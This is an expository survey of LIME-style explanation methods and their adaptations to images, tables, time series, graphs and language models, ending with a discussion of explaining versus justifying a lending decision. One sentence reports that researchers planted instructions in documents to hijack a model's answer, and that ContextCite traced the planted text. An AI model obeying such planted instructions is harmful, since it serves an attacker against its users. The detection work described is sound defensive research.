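Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME for images on a photograph that includes an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception, a neural network that classifies photographs, gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. To explain these figures, LIME first uses a segmentation program to cut the photograph into patches of adjacent, similar pixels, known as superpixels. It then greys out random sets of patches and fits its surrogate as usual. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the software's default settings as 50 patches and 1,000 altered photographs, which cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of patches.

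LIME explains each class separately, so one photograph has three explanations. For each class, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the surrogate to ten patches, showed those that supported the class and left the rest grey. The explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which they think caused the network's mistake. They argue that such an explanation should increase trust in the network, even though its top answer was wrong, because the mistake was reasonable.

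The example illustrates an explanation of an image well, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because it is a single photograph and the only check is that the highlighted patches make sense to people. The result also depends on where the patches begin and end. Suppose that the network gave "electric guitar" 0.3 whenever at least half of the fretboard was visible, and 0 otherwise. If the fretboard is one patch, its weight is 0.3. If the segmentation program cuts it in half, the score drops only when both halves are hidden. With equal weights for all versions, each half then gets 0.15. With a very narrow kernel, which allows for only one change at a time, each half gets 0, so the explanation leaves out the fretboard.

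Segmentation programs divide an image by edges and colours, so the patches may not match objects such as a fretboard. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work on medical images, reports that automatic division fails when one object partly covers another or when the image is noisy. Noise can make some patches much larger than others, which changes the areas that LIME marks as important. In the LIMEcraft software, a user can outline an object such as a skin lesion or a car, and the program uses that outline when it divides the image. This should give a doctor patches that she recognises, but it takes her time for every image. If the network relies on something she didn't think to outline, such as a ruler beside the lesion, the automatic patches still have to separate it from its surroundings.

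### Ranges in a table

LIME rewrites a table's features, even though people can often read them already, because its surrogate works with components that are present or absent. For a feature with a few categories, "present" can mean "has the same category as the case". For numbers, requiring an exact match would be too strict. Sokol and Flach give the example of a food with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. If the component were "exactly 70 g", a food with no sugar and one made entirely of sugar would both count as lacking it. LIME therefore sorts numbers into ranges, called bins.

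By default the ranges are quartiles, each holding a quarter of the data. They depend on how the data are distributed, not on how the black box behaves. Suppose the invented lender counts a job tenure of less than 12 months as short, while the lowest quartile of applicants runs up to 20 months. LIME's explanation would then list a tenure of up to 20 months as raising the applicant's risk. She might wait until she had 20 months of tenure to reapply, although 12 would have been enough.

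Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe the two random choices a program makes to turn the representation back into a record. It first picks one of the other ranges, then draws a value from it, for example from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that range. "Absent" therefore stands for a mixture of values from the other ranges. For example, a car insurer's system might give drivers aged 25 to 69 a risk of 0.2, younger drivers 0.8 and older drivers 0.4. To explain the figure for a driver of 45, LIME replaces her age with one outside her range. If it picks younger and older ages equally often, the average risk outside her range is 0.6, and her age gets a weight of −0.4. With the same system and the same driver, the weight is −0.56 if nine in ten of the replacements are young, and −0.24 if nine in ten are old.

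Sokol and Flach point out that this allows manipulation. An insurer that wanted to make age look less important could fill the sample with older drivers, and the explanation would not show that it had done so.

Sokol and Flach suggest choosing the ranges with a decision tree trained on the black box's outputs, so that the boundaries fall where the outputs change. For the lender, such a tree should find the boundary at 12 months. They compared trees with quartiles on four data sets, measuring how much the outcomes varied within each region the ranges defined. On data about house prices, a tree needed 80 regions to do better than quartiles did with 441. On data about diabetes, it needed 224 regions to do better than quartiles did with 428. The experiment used the true outcomes in place of a black box's outputs. The comparison is somewhat biased towards trees, because they were scored on the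 same outcomes they had learned from, whereas quartiles ignore outcomes. Still, a method that can query the black box can learn from its outputs, so it makes sense to use them when setting the ranges.

A program can also avoid the random step by generating whole records near the case, submitting them to the black box and only then converting them into ones and zeros, instead of perturbing the list and working back. Each list then belongs to a known record with a known output. However, the program needs a definition of "near", because it no longer gets its neighbours by switching off components of the case. This method also still merges ranges. A driver of 20 and a driver of 75 get the same zero, so a linear surrogate has to give both the same prediction if they are otherwise alike.

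### No neutral colour

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a patch means replacing its pixels with other values. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying patches out, but according to Sokol and Flach, LIME fills each hidden patch with its own average colour, which can leave much of the picture recognisable.

They show this with a photograph that a network classed as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 84%. They cut the photograph into 11 patches and covered all but one. The probability of "Eskimo dog" was still 78% when they filled each covered patch with its average colour, but it was 56% with a different random colour for each patch and 15% with black. The average colours had turned the photograph into a mosaic in which the dog's outline was still visible. Because the network's outputs for the original and for such mosaics differ little, LIME would give the patches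 small weights, even though together they contain nearly all of the dog.

Sokol and Flach then ran a larger test on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. They cut each photograph into between 5 and 40 patches, covered more and more of them in random order, and recorded how far the probability of the original top class moved. They tried 11 ways of choosing the covering colours. Covering each patch with its own average colour moved the probability least, and the difference grew as the patches got smaller, because a small patch tends to be nearly one colour already. Black, white, red, green, blue and pink all had about the same effect. Sokol and Flach conclude that people should avoid average colours. They also question a well-known LIME explanation that attributed a classifier's "wolf" label to snow, since the average colour of a patch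 of snow still looks like snow.

Sokol and Flach argue convincingly against average colours, but it is less clear that the other colours work. A big fall in probability may mean that black paint removed the evidence for a dog, or that the network treated the black shapes as evidence for something else. Colours with similar average effects may still not be neutral for a particular photograph. Blue, as Sokol and Flach mention, may suggest sky or water, so covering a dog with blue could raise the probability of a boat.

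In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's explanation approaches a fixed limit as the number of altered photographs grows, and they give a formula for that limit. More queries therefore remove the variation between runs caused by sampling, but they can't remove the effect of the patches or the fill, which are part of what LIME is measuring. Garreau and Mardaoui also find that the weight of a patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels, so LIME can approximate these sums without access to the gradient.

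The connection is easy to check for a linear black box, which multiplies the value *xₚ* of each pixel by a number *wₚ* and adds up the results. If *rₚ* is the value that replaces pixel *p* when its patch is hidden, then hiding the patch lowers the output by

Σ over p in the patch of wₚ × (xₚ − rₚ)

This is the patch's weight in a surrogate that keeps every patch. It is also the sum of the pixels' integrated gradients if the baseline is the photograph with every patch hidden. Suppose a patch has four pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, and *wₚ* is 0.1 for each. If the fill is black (brightness 0), the patch gets a weight of 0.32. If the fill is the patch's average brightness, 0.8, the differences cancel out and the weight is 0. With the average as the fill, LIME would therefore give every patch a weight of 0 if the black box responded only to total brightness, however many queries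 LIME made.

### Removing a feature realistically

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat the choice of fill as one instance of a problem that many methods share. They show that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine (such as one prediction or the error over a whole data set), and how they summarise each feature's influence. By recombining these choices, Covert and colleagues created and compared more than 60 new methods.

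In this scheme, LIME for images and LIME for tables examine the same behaviour and both summarise influence with an additive model, but they remove features differently. The image version replaces a feature with a default value, while the table version draws replacements from a distribution. So although both are called LIME, a weight of 0.3 for an image patch doesn't measure the same thing as a weight of 0.3 for an income range.

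Covert and colleagues relate removal to a familiar way of reasoning about causes, asking what would have happened if one factor had been missing. This works well when it is clear what the world would be like without that factor. A loan applicant without missed payments is easy to imagine, and the lender sees many such applicants. But the network's training images probably didn't include a dog with a grey polygon in place of its head, so its output for that image is as hard to interpret as in the tests that delete highly ranked features.

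*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes LIME-G, a variant of LIME in which an image-generating model fills the removed parts of the image with plausible content. The rest of LIME stays the same. This is close to what Covert and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. They argue that conditional averaging, where the replacement has to fit the features that remain, is the only kind of removal consistent with the axioms of probability. They also show that several simpler kinds of removal approximate it.

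Realistic filling also has a drawback. If LIME-G hides the guitar's fretboard but leaves the body and the strings, the most plausible filling is another fretboard. The network's answer would then barely change, and the fretboard would get almost no weight, even if the network had relied on it completely. Conditional averaging had the same problem when it gave renting half the credit for savings. Averaging over plausible values measures what a feature adds to the information in the others. A crude grey patch may better show which pixels the network used, provided that the network handles grey patches sensibly.

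Another way to deal with the gap is through training. Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues describe train a separate model for every set of features, and one trains the model itself with features missing, so that it learns to handle their absence. A developer can do this, but the refused applicant's adviser can't, because the adviser can only query the lender's system. Methods with the cleanest definitions of "absent" therefore tend to lose the ability to work with any model, which was the reason for relying on queries.

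### Sepia photographs and the binary format

Better patches and fills don't help if the black box responds to a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues say, for example, that no list of present and absent patches can explain a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

To see why, suppose that the model's probability for "retro" is the share of the photograph that is sepia, and that an entirely sepia photograph is divided into 50 patches of equal size. If LIME fills hidden patches with their average colour, they stay sepia, so the probability stays at 1 and every patch gets a weight of 0. If LIME uses neutral grey, each hidden patch lowers the probability by 0.02, so every patch gets a weight of 0.02. Because these weights are equal, if LIME shows the user only ten patches, the selection is arbitrary. In both cases a surrogate with all 50 patches reproduces the model's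 outputs perfectly, so its fidelity doesn't reveal that the explanation has left out the colour.

Guidotti and colleagues criticize LIME more broadly for forcing every type of data into a binary format "which is claimed to be human interpretable". Their objection is partly that the format loses information, since drivers aged 20 and 75 can get the same zero, and partly that nobody has shown the result to be readable.

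LIME's users can change the format to keep information that would otherwise be lost. Someone who suspects that colour matters can add a component called "sepia tone", which is removed by converting the photograph to neutral colours. Removing it would take the probability of "retro" from 1 to 0, so LIME would give it a weight of 1. Tables don't need the binary format, because a decision tree can serve as the surrogate and use the original features directly, as LORE's trees do. Sokol and Flach recommend trees because a tree finds its own ranges and can treat young and old drivers differently.

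Guidotti and colleagues have the stronger argument about readability, at least for tables. Most people understand what it means for a word to be missing from a sentence, but far fewer would guess that a weight for "tenure of up to 20 months" compares the applicant with a random mixture of everyone who has been in a job for longer.

A developer also has to know what to look for to change the format. Developers will use the standard patches unless they already suspect that the model responds to sepia. If they do, they can add the component and confirm their suspicion with a couple of queries, so they hardly need LIME.

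## Time series, graphs and generated text

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues found explanation methods only for tables, text and images. Researchers have since built them for time series, graphs and language models that write whole passages. For each, they had to decide again what the components are and what it means for one to be absent. For language models, they also had to choose a number to explain, because the output is a passage of text rather than the probability of a class.

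### Time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or a machine's temperature readings. A single reading, like a single pixel, means little to a person, so adaptations of LIME usually cut the series into segments and treat each segment as a component.

A program can't delete a segment the way it deletes a word. Many classifiers accept only series of a fixed length, and a deletion would also move every later reading to an earlier time. The program has to put something in the gap, and the choice can decide the explanation. Take an invented classifier that raises an alarm whenever the temperature rises by more than 10 degrees between two readings, and a series with three segments:

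20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 35, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20

The alarm comes from the rise of 15 degrees in the middle segment. If the program replaces that segment with zeros, the temperature rises by 20 degrees where the third segment begins, so the alarm stays on and the middle segment appears to have no effect. Replacing the segment with a straight line between the readings on either side would keep the temperature at 20 and turn the alarm off. Zeros are worse still on a heart trace, where they produce a flat line that a classifier may treat as a stopped heart.

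Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, designed a version of LIME around these choices. Their program slides a short window along the series and, at each position, finds the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series. While the series keeps to one pattern, the best match moves along with the window. A jump in the match's position suggests a boundary between segments. To hide a segment, the program replaces it with an estimate of the rhythm that persists through the series. It measures the distance between the altered series and the original by dynamic time warping, which stretches or shrinks one series in time to line it up with the other, so a slightly late heartbeat doesn't count as a large change.

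This filler is realistic because it keeps whatever is constant in the series, but this can also hide a classifier's dependence on the constant part. If a classifier detects a fast heart rate, every filled gap keeps the fast rate, so the output hardly changes and every segment gets a weight near 0. As with the sepia photographs, a user who suspects this could add a component for the fast rate, and the program would switch it off by slowing the whole series down.

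To adapt LIME to time series, researchers could keep its random lists of ones and zeros and its weighted regression, but they had to design the segmentation, the filler for removed segments and the distance measure.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and in a payment network, the nodes are customers and the edges are transfers. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and repeats this a few times, so its prediction for one node can depend on nodes several steps away.

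Deleting a node from a graph changes the influence of the nodes that remain. Suppose a lender sets an applicant's risk to the average for the three people she exchanges money with. If their risks are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, hers is 0.4. Deleting the person with a risk of 0.1 raises hers to 0.55, because the other two now count for half each instead of a third. Keeping that person but setting their risk to 0 lowers hers to about 0.37. The same person therefore appears to reduce her risk under the first test and to increase it slightly under the second.

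Deleting a node also deletes its edges, which can split the graph into disconnected parts. In a molecule, removing one atom from a ring leaves a chain, which is a different kind of molecule and may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) explains the prediction for one node without deleting anything. It collects the real nodes within a few steps of that node, along with the network's predictions for them. It then uses a form of Lasso that allows for curved relationships to pick a few features that vary with the predictions. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it is model-agnostic. But it produces only a list of features and doesn't show which edges mattered. It also can't detect the influence of a feature that has the same value in all the nearby nodes, however much the network relies on it.

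*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. It multiplies each edge by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens the edge instead of removing it, and adjusts these numbers by following the network's gradient. A penalty on their sum keeps the selected part small. A similar set of numbers selects features. The paper calls the method model-agnostic because it works on any graph neural network, but it is not model-agnostic by the definition used here because it needs gradients.

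| | GraphLIME | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Real nodes near the one in question | The same graph with edges and features faded |
| What it returns | A few features | A small subgraph and a few features |
| What it needs | Outputs | Gradients |
| Model-agnostic | Yes | No |

GraphLIME fits a sparse local surrogate, as LIME does, but uses real neighbours instead of perturbations. GNNExplainer also hides components, but it has no surrogate and doesn't sample a separate set of perturbations. Neither method keeps LIME's step of turning a list of components back into an altered input, because there is no neutral way to remove part of a graph.

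### Turning a passage into a number

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A program that can read these probabilities can alter the prompt and compute how probable the original passage would then be, without having the model write anything new.

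The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. A passage of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.01. Explanation methods therefore work with logarithms. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the logarithms over the tokens:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x)

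Here *y* is the original output, ℓ is its length in tokens and *x* is the altered prompt. The paper uses "scalarizer" for any function that turns an output into a number.

When a model returns only text, as many commercial models do, the program has to let it write a new passage from the altered prompt and measure how similar that passage is to the original one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several similarity measures. One compares embeddings of the two passages, another, BERTScore, matches their tokens by meaning, and a third uses a separate model to estimate whether one passage implies the other.

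These scores measure slightly different things. If the model originally wrote "The meeting is on Friday" and is now more likely to write "The meeting takes place on Friday", the probability of the original wording falls although the meaning is the same. A similarity score would barely change, but it might also barely change if "Friday" became "Monday", which would matter more to a reader.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that explanations based on log probabilities ranked the parts of a prompt differently from those based on similarity. They recommend log probabilities where a model provides them, because the resulting explanations did well on whichever score the test used. They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company to compare explanations of summaries. The participants judged explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on log probabilities,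 and from this they infer that explanations may sometimes be no worse when only the model's text is available. That inference is weak, because the participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlighted text, so they could judge whether an explanation looked right but not whether it matched how the model had used the article.

### Which sentences led to the statement

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) examines which sentences led a model to write a particular statement when it answers a question from documents in its prompt. This differs from finding a sentence that supports the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the statement, even though nothing in the documents may support it.

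Their program splits the documents into *d* sentences and draws random lists of ones and zeros, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying. For each list *v* it deletes the sentences marked 0 and computes *f(v)*, the probability of the original statement. It then uses Lasso to fit

log [ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the logit because a logit, like a sum of weights, can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The weights are the explanation. To explain one statement within a longer response, the program keeps the earlier part of the response and scores only that statement's tokens.

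ContextCite counts all perturbations equally instead of using a kernel as LIME does. On average, each perturbation leaves out half the sentences, so a sentence's weight describes its effect across many shortened documents. This makes the explanation less local than LIME's, but it helps when a document repeats information. If two sentences state the same fact, a test that removes one sentence at a time gives both a weight of 0. ContextCite splits the credit between them, as equal weighting did with the two halves of the fretboard.

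In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the program used 32 queries for a document of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights and an intercept from 32 results, but lasso can still find a good answer if most of the true weights are close to zero. To check whether they are, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two. They found few relevant sentences, even in long documents. In the Antarctic example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the statement, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A statement that draws on dozens of sentences would need more queries.

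Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested fidelity in two ways. In one, they removed the one, three or five sentences with the highest weights and measured how far the log probability of the statement fell. In the other, they removed random sets of sentences and measured the rank correlation between the actual probabilities and the summed weights of the remaining sentences. They tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With only 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi.

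The second test is more demanding because it measures how well the weights predict the effect of removing several sentences together. But its score is a rank correlation, which ignores size, so the score would be the same if every weight were half what it should be. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that ContextCite can find the important sentences than that its weights show how much each sentence matters.

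Finding the sentences that influenced an answer is enough for some purposes. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, the planted text had the highest weight more than 95% of the time, so a person who checked only the top sentence would have caught nearly all of these attacks.

### What an absent word leaves behind

ContextCite deletes whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text. Deleting single words often doesn't. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position of a missing token and average over everything that could stand there. If *r* is the response and *p* the prompt, the score of the token at position μ is

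A = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with the token at μ unknown) ]

The denominator has one term for each token in the model's vocabulary, weighted by how probable that token is given the rest of the prompt. This is the same conditional averaging that the Shapley methods use, and it can likewise give a low score to a word the model relies on. In "the Los Angeles Dodgers", for example, "Angeles" scores close to 0 because its neighbours make it nearly certain. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

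*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to write the replacements. The program chooses which words to mask, and the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, fills the gaps without changing the other words. Half of the 20 variants for each text are meant to keep the classifier's decision and half to reverse it. The program then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

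They tested it on classifiers, not on generated text. From each of three collections, they took 50 short texts that a BERT model had classified correctly, and compared each method's ranking of the words with the words human annotators had marked as reasons. The table gives the AUC, where a random ranking would score 0.5. The second row is 1 minus the first, which is what LIME would have scored if its ranking had been reversed.

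| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME, ranking reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34% to 135%. But on two of the three collections, LIME scored far below chance, and reversing its ranking would have beaten LIME-LLM. Noise from broken sentences would push a score towards 0.5, so it cannot explain scores far below 0.5. Something systematic must have reversed the ranking, perhaps a mismatch between the class LIME explained and the class the annotators had in mind. Until someone finds the cause, these comparisons show little about whether fluent replacements help.

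Mihaila and colleagues call their measure fidelity, but it scores agreement with annotators, which shows whether an explanation is plausible to people. A classifier may reach the right answer from words that no annotator would mark. LIME-LLM may also favour the human answer by design, since it tends to mask words that look important, such as strongly emotional ones, and prompts Claude for changes that ought to reverse the decision. The explanation may therefore partly reflect how Claude processes sentiment. Removing the highest-ranked words and querying the classifier again would have tested fidelity more directly.

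The second model can also refuse requests. Mihaila and colleagues compared their method with LLiMe, an earlier one in which a language model paraphrases the whole text. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

### Long prompts and the cost of a query

A classifier may answer thousands of queries in seconds, but each query to a large language model takes time and money, and a contract can run to thousands of words. To limit the number of queries, MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores whole sentences. It then breaks a few high-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores everything again.

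Its version of LIME also makes the number of queries proportional to the number of units, for example ten per unit, and alters only a few units at a time so that the perturbations stay close to the original. For a document with 50 sentences of 20 words each, scoring all 1,000 words at once would take 10,000 queries, while scoring the sentences takes 500. If the program then splits three sentences into words, it has 47 sentences and 60 words to score, which takes another 1,070 queries, for a total of 1,570. But if a sentence scores low as a whole because one word pushes the output up and another pushes it down, the program doesn't split it and so never scores those words separately.

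To test MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to a fifth of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and measured how much the output changed. They compared it with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software. For a small summarisation model, MExGen's version of LIME scored 14.7 against 10.7 on one collection of news articles and 13.5 against 9.7 on another. For a model of 20 billion parameters that they could reach only through a text interface, the scores were 21.3 against 20.0 and 31.7 against 30.7. The advantage was over a third for the small model but under 7% for the large one, the kind of model that people most need to explain. In the user study, practitioners had no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and finer ones.

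*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the narrowing further by giving it to a cheaper model, called a proxy. In its example, the question is which state's law governs a 6,000-word contract. The proxy runs LIME on the paragraphs, keeps the best, runs it again on their sentences, and so on. The program then queries the more expensive model on copies of the contract in which random words are deleted from the surviving passages and everything else is unchanged.

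The tests used yes-or-no questions about contracts and scientific papers, so the output was again a single probability. Each method was scored by deleting between 1 and 100 of its top words and averaging the fall in the probability of the original answer. With GPT-4o and contracts, the average fall was 0.481 for Focus-LIME and 0 for ordinary LIME with 1,000 queries. The zero is plausible because 1,000 queries can't rank 6,000 words reliably, and deleting 100 words chosen almost at random from 6,000 would remove about one word from a 50-word clause.

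A version without a proxy scored 0.489, so the improvement comes from narrowing the neighbourhood, and the proxy only makes it cheaper. A proxy can't replace GPT-4o altogether, though. Explanations that came entirely from the proxy, with 10,000 queries over the whole document, also scored 0. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy's disagreement with GPT-4o, because those explanations also had to rank every word in the document.

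Liu and colleagues also tried narrowing on film reviews of about 228 words, where it improved the same measure by 11.4% on average. But some of that improvement may be luck. They fixed the least important words one at a time and reported the best neighbourhood they found, and if they chose it by the same measure, narrowing could not have scored worse than the starting point. Their comparison with lawyers is more useful. When Focus-LIME listed twice as many words as the lawyers had marked as evidence in a contract, its list contained 91% of the words they had marked.

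### A surrogate trained in advance

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) query the language model before anyone asks for an explanation. They collect prompts and responses and train a surrogate to assign each pair an energy, a number that should be low when the prompt and response belong together. The surrogate learns by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones, including pairs of fragments, so it has to connect particular sentences rather than rely on the general topic.

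A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences for each sentence of the response. The selection should have low energy together with the response sentence, while the prompt sentences left out should have high energy. A penalty keeps the selection short. Training takes 20,000 queries to the language model, after which the interpreter explains responses without querying it.

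Rezaee and colleagues calculate that the training saves queries overall after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME makes 1,000 queries per prompt. But their prompts average about 15 sentences. At MExGen's example rate of ten queries per sentence, LIME would need 150 queries per prompt, and the training would save queries overall only after about 133 prompts.

To measure faithfulness, they gave the language model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and checked each time how well it preserved the original statement. If the selection is faithful, the gap between the two results should be large. The table shows this gap under three measures of preservation for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote short biographies from lists of facts. String matching selects the facts that share words with the statement.

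| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text access only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME was more faithful than the interpreter on every measure, and string matching was more faithful on two of the three. The same held for a second model, Gemma-2-9B. The task favours string matching, because a biography repeats the wording of its facts, but that does not explain why LIME was also more faithful. The interpreter has learned which sentences tend to go together across many prompts, and it does not test what the language model does with the prompt being explained. It suits someone who has to screen thousands of responses and can tolerate errors, but querying the model is better for a single disputed response.

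### Influence through earlier sentences

A language model uses its earlier output as it writes, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer through an intermediate step. Suppose the prompt says that Ann has 3 apples, that she buys 5 more, and that half of her apples are green. The model writes "She now has 8 apples" and then "So 4 are green". If a method explains the second sentence while leaving the first in place, deleting the fact that Ann has 3 apples will change little, because the model can still use the total of 8. ContextCite explains single statements this way.

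Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the indirect influence with a method called CAGE. They apply an existing attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring the influence of the prompt sentences and of all earlier generated sentences. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. The results form a matrix *A*, with one row for each sentence, and the total influence along all paths is

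Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text. (Other researchers build attribution graphs from a model's internal components, which is a different technique.)

In the example, suppose "She now has 8 apples" gets 0.5 of its influence from each of the first two facts, and "So 4 are green" gets 0.6 from that sentence and 0.4 from the third fact. A method that counts only direct influence would credit only the third fact in the prompt. CAGE also divides the 0.6 equally between the first two facts, so the three facts get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

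Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on two Llama and two Qwen models, using five underlying methods. Their headline figure, an average improvement of 40%, comes from school mathematics problems padded with "Unrelated sentence." They counted a real sentence of the problem as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. By this measure, CAGE would cover all three facts about the apples, and direct attribution would cover none. The measure assumes the model used every sentence about equally, and CAGE tends to spread credit out. Even so, the best average coverage was only 0.635.

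Walker and Ewetz also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main tables, by an average of 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on two other collections. These smaller figures are the better evidence, because they depend on the model's behaviour and not on an assumption about which sentences it should have used. They didn't compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, so a sentence that made the answer less likely appears to have had no influence.

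CAGE is only as model-agnostic as the attribution method it starts from. Three of the five methods alter the text and compare outputs, but they need probabilities as well as the text itself, and the other two need gradients. CAGE also has no surrogate of its own. ContextCite and MExGen's version of LIME stay closer to the original LIME, using the same lists of ones and zeros and the same kind of linear surrogate, but their designers had to invent the score and choose units large enough to keep the number of queries manageable. LIME has no counterpart to CAGE's paths, because a classifier gives its answer in one step and does not take that answer as input.

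## From explaining a decision to justifying it

The methods described so far show what a system responds to. Even a perfect explanation does not establish whether the system ought to respond to those things.

A second invented lender uses a system that starts every applicant at a score of 0.2, adds 0.4 if her postcode is in the north of the city, and refuses anyone whose score is above 0.5. The system has no record of applicants' ethnicity. But most people in the north belong to an ethnic minority, and most people in the south do not.

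### A postcode as the reason

A woman from the north applies, and the lender refuses her. LIME gives her postcode a weight of 0.4 at any kernel width, because the system is linear. The postcode's Shapley value, measured against a southern applicant, is also 0.4. The anchor is "northern postcode", with a precision of 100%, and the nearest counterfactual is a southern postcode. The explanation avoids the usual technical problems because it is short, stable and exactly right for every applicant.

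She can still object to the decision. Suppose that 5,000 people apply:

| | Northern postcode | Southern postcode | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| Other applicants | 200 | 3,600 | 5% |

No explanation of her refusal contains these figures, because they depend on who lives where as well as on the system. An explanation in terms of the system's inputs can't include ethnicity either, since ethnicity isn't an input.

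The lender might reply that northerners repay less often. Perhaps its records from before it adopted the rule show that 12% of northern borrowers defaulted and only 6% of southern ones. That is a reason for the rule, but income may account for the whole difference. The default rates would be 12% and 6% if, in both regions, 15% of borrowers with low incomes and 5% of all other borrowers defaulted, and if 70% of northern borrowers but only 10% of southern ones had low incomes. In that case, a northerner with a good income is less likely to default (5%) than the average southerner (6%), but the lender still refuses her, even though it could have asked about her income.

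If the difference remained among people with the same income, the postcode would give the lender information that income does not. People could still dispute whether a bank may hold her neighbours' defaults against her, and they would have to settle that by appeal to law or ethics. The explanation helps by showing what the decision was based on, so that they know what to argue about and which figures to collect.

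A justification also needs a faithful explanation. Suppose the woman has missed payments on earlier debts and the lender cites them in its letter. Missed payments could justify a refusal, but they played no part in this one, because the system refuses northerners who have never missed a payment and approves southerners who have. Knowing the real reason may not get her the loan, since a loan officer who reviewed her case might refuse her for the missed payments, but it matters to other northerners, whom the system refuses even if they have never missed one.

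### What she needs to contest it

Once the woman knows that her postcode decided the refusal, she knows to check it for errors. She may have moved south last month, so that the lender's record is out of date, or the system may have put her street on the wrong side of the boundary. If the record is right, she can still object to the rule itself, but she would need the figures on ethnicity, income and default, which the lender or a regulator would have to supply.

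She also needs somebody with the power to reverse the decision. A lender can explain a refusal but offer no appeal. It can also have a loan officer review her file afresh without telling her why she was refused, which lets her argue her case but leaves her guessing which points to address.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls a decision contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision there. Leonelli argues that LIME and SHAP can't support this. Someone who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing a different program, built on a different logic, that approximates the system.

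The objection is fair for surrogate weights that nobody has checked, but not for every explanation produced after the fact. For example, "With a southern postcode we would have approved you" is a claim about the system's own output, and one query can confirm it. Once it is confirmed, the woman is disputing what the system actually does.

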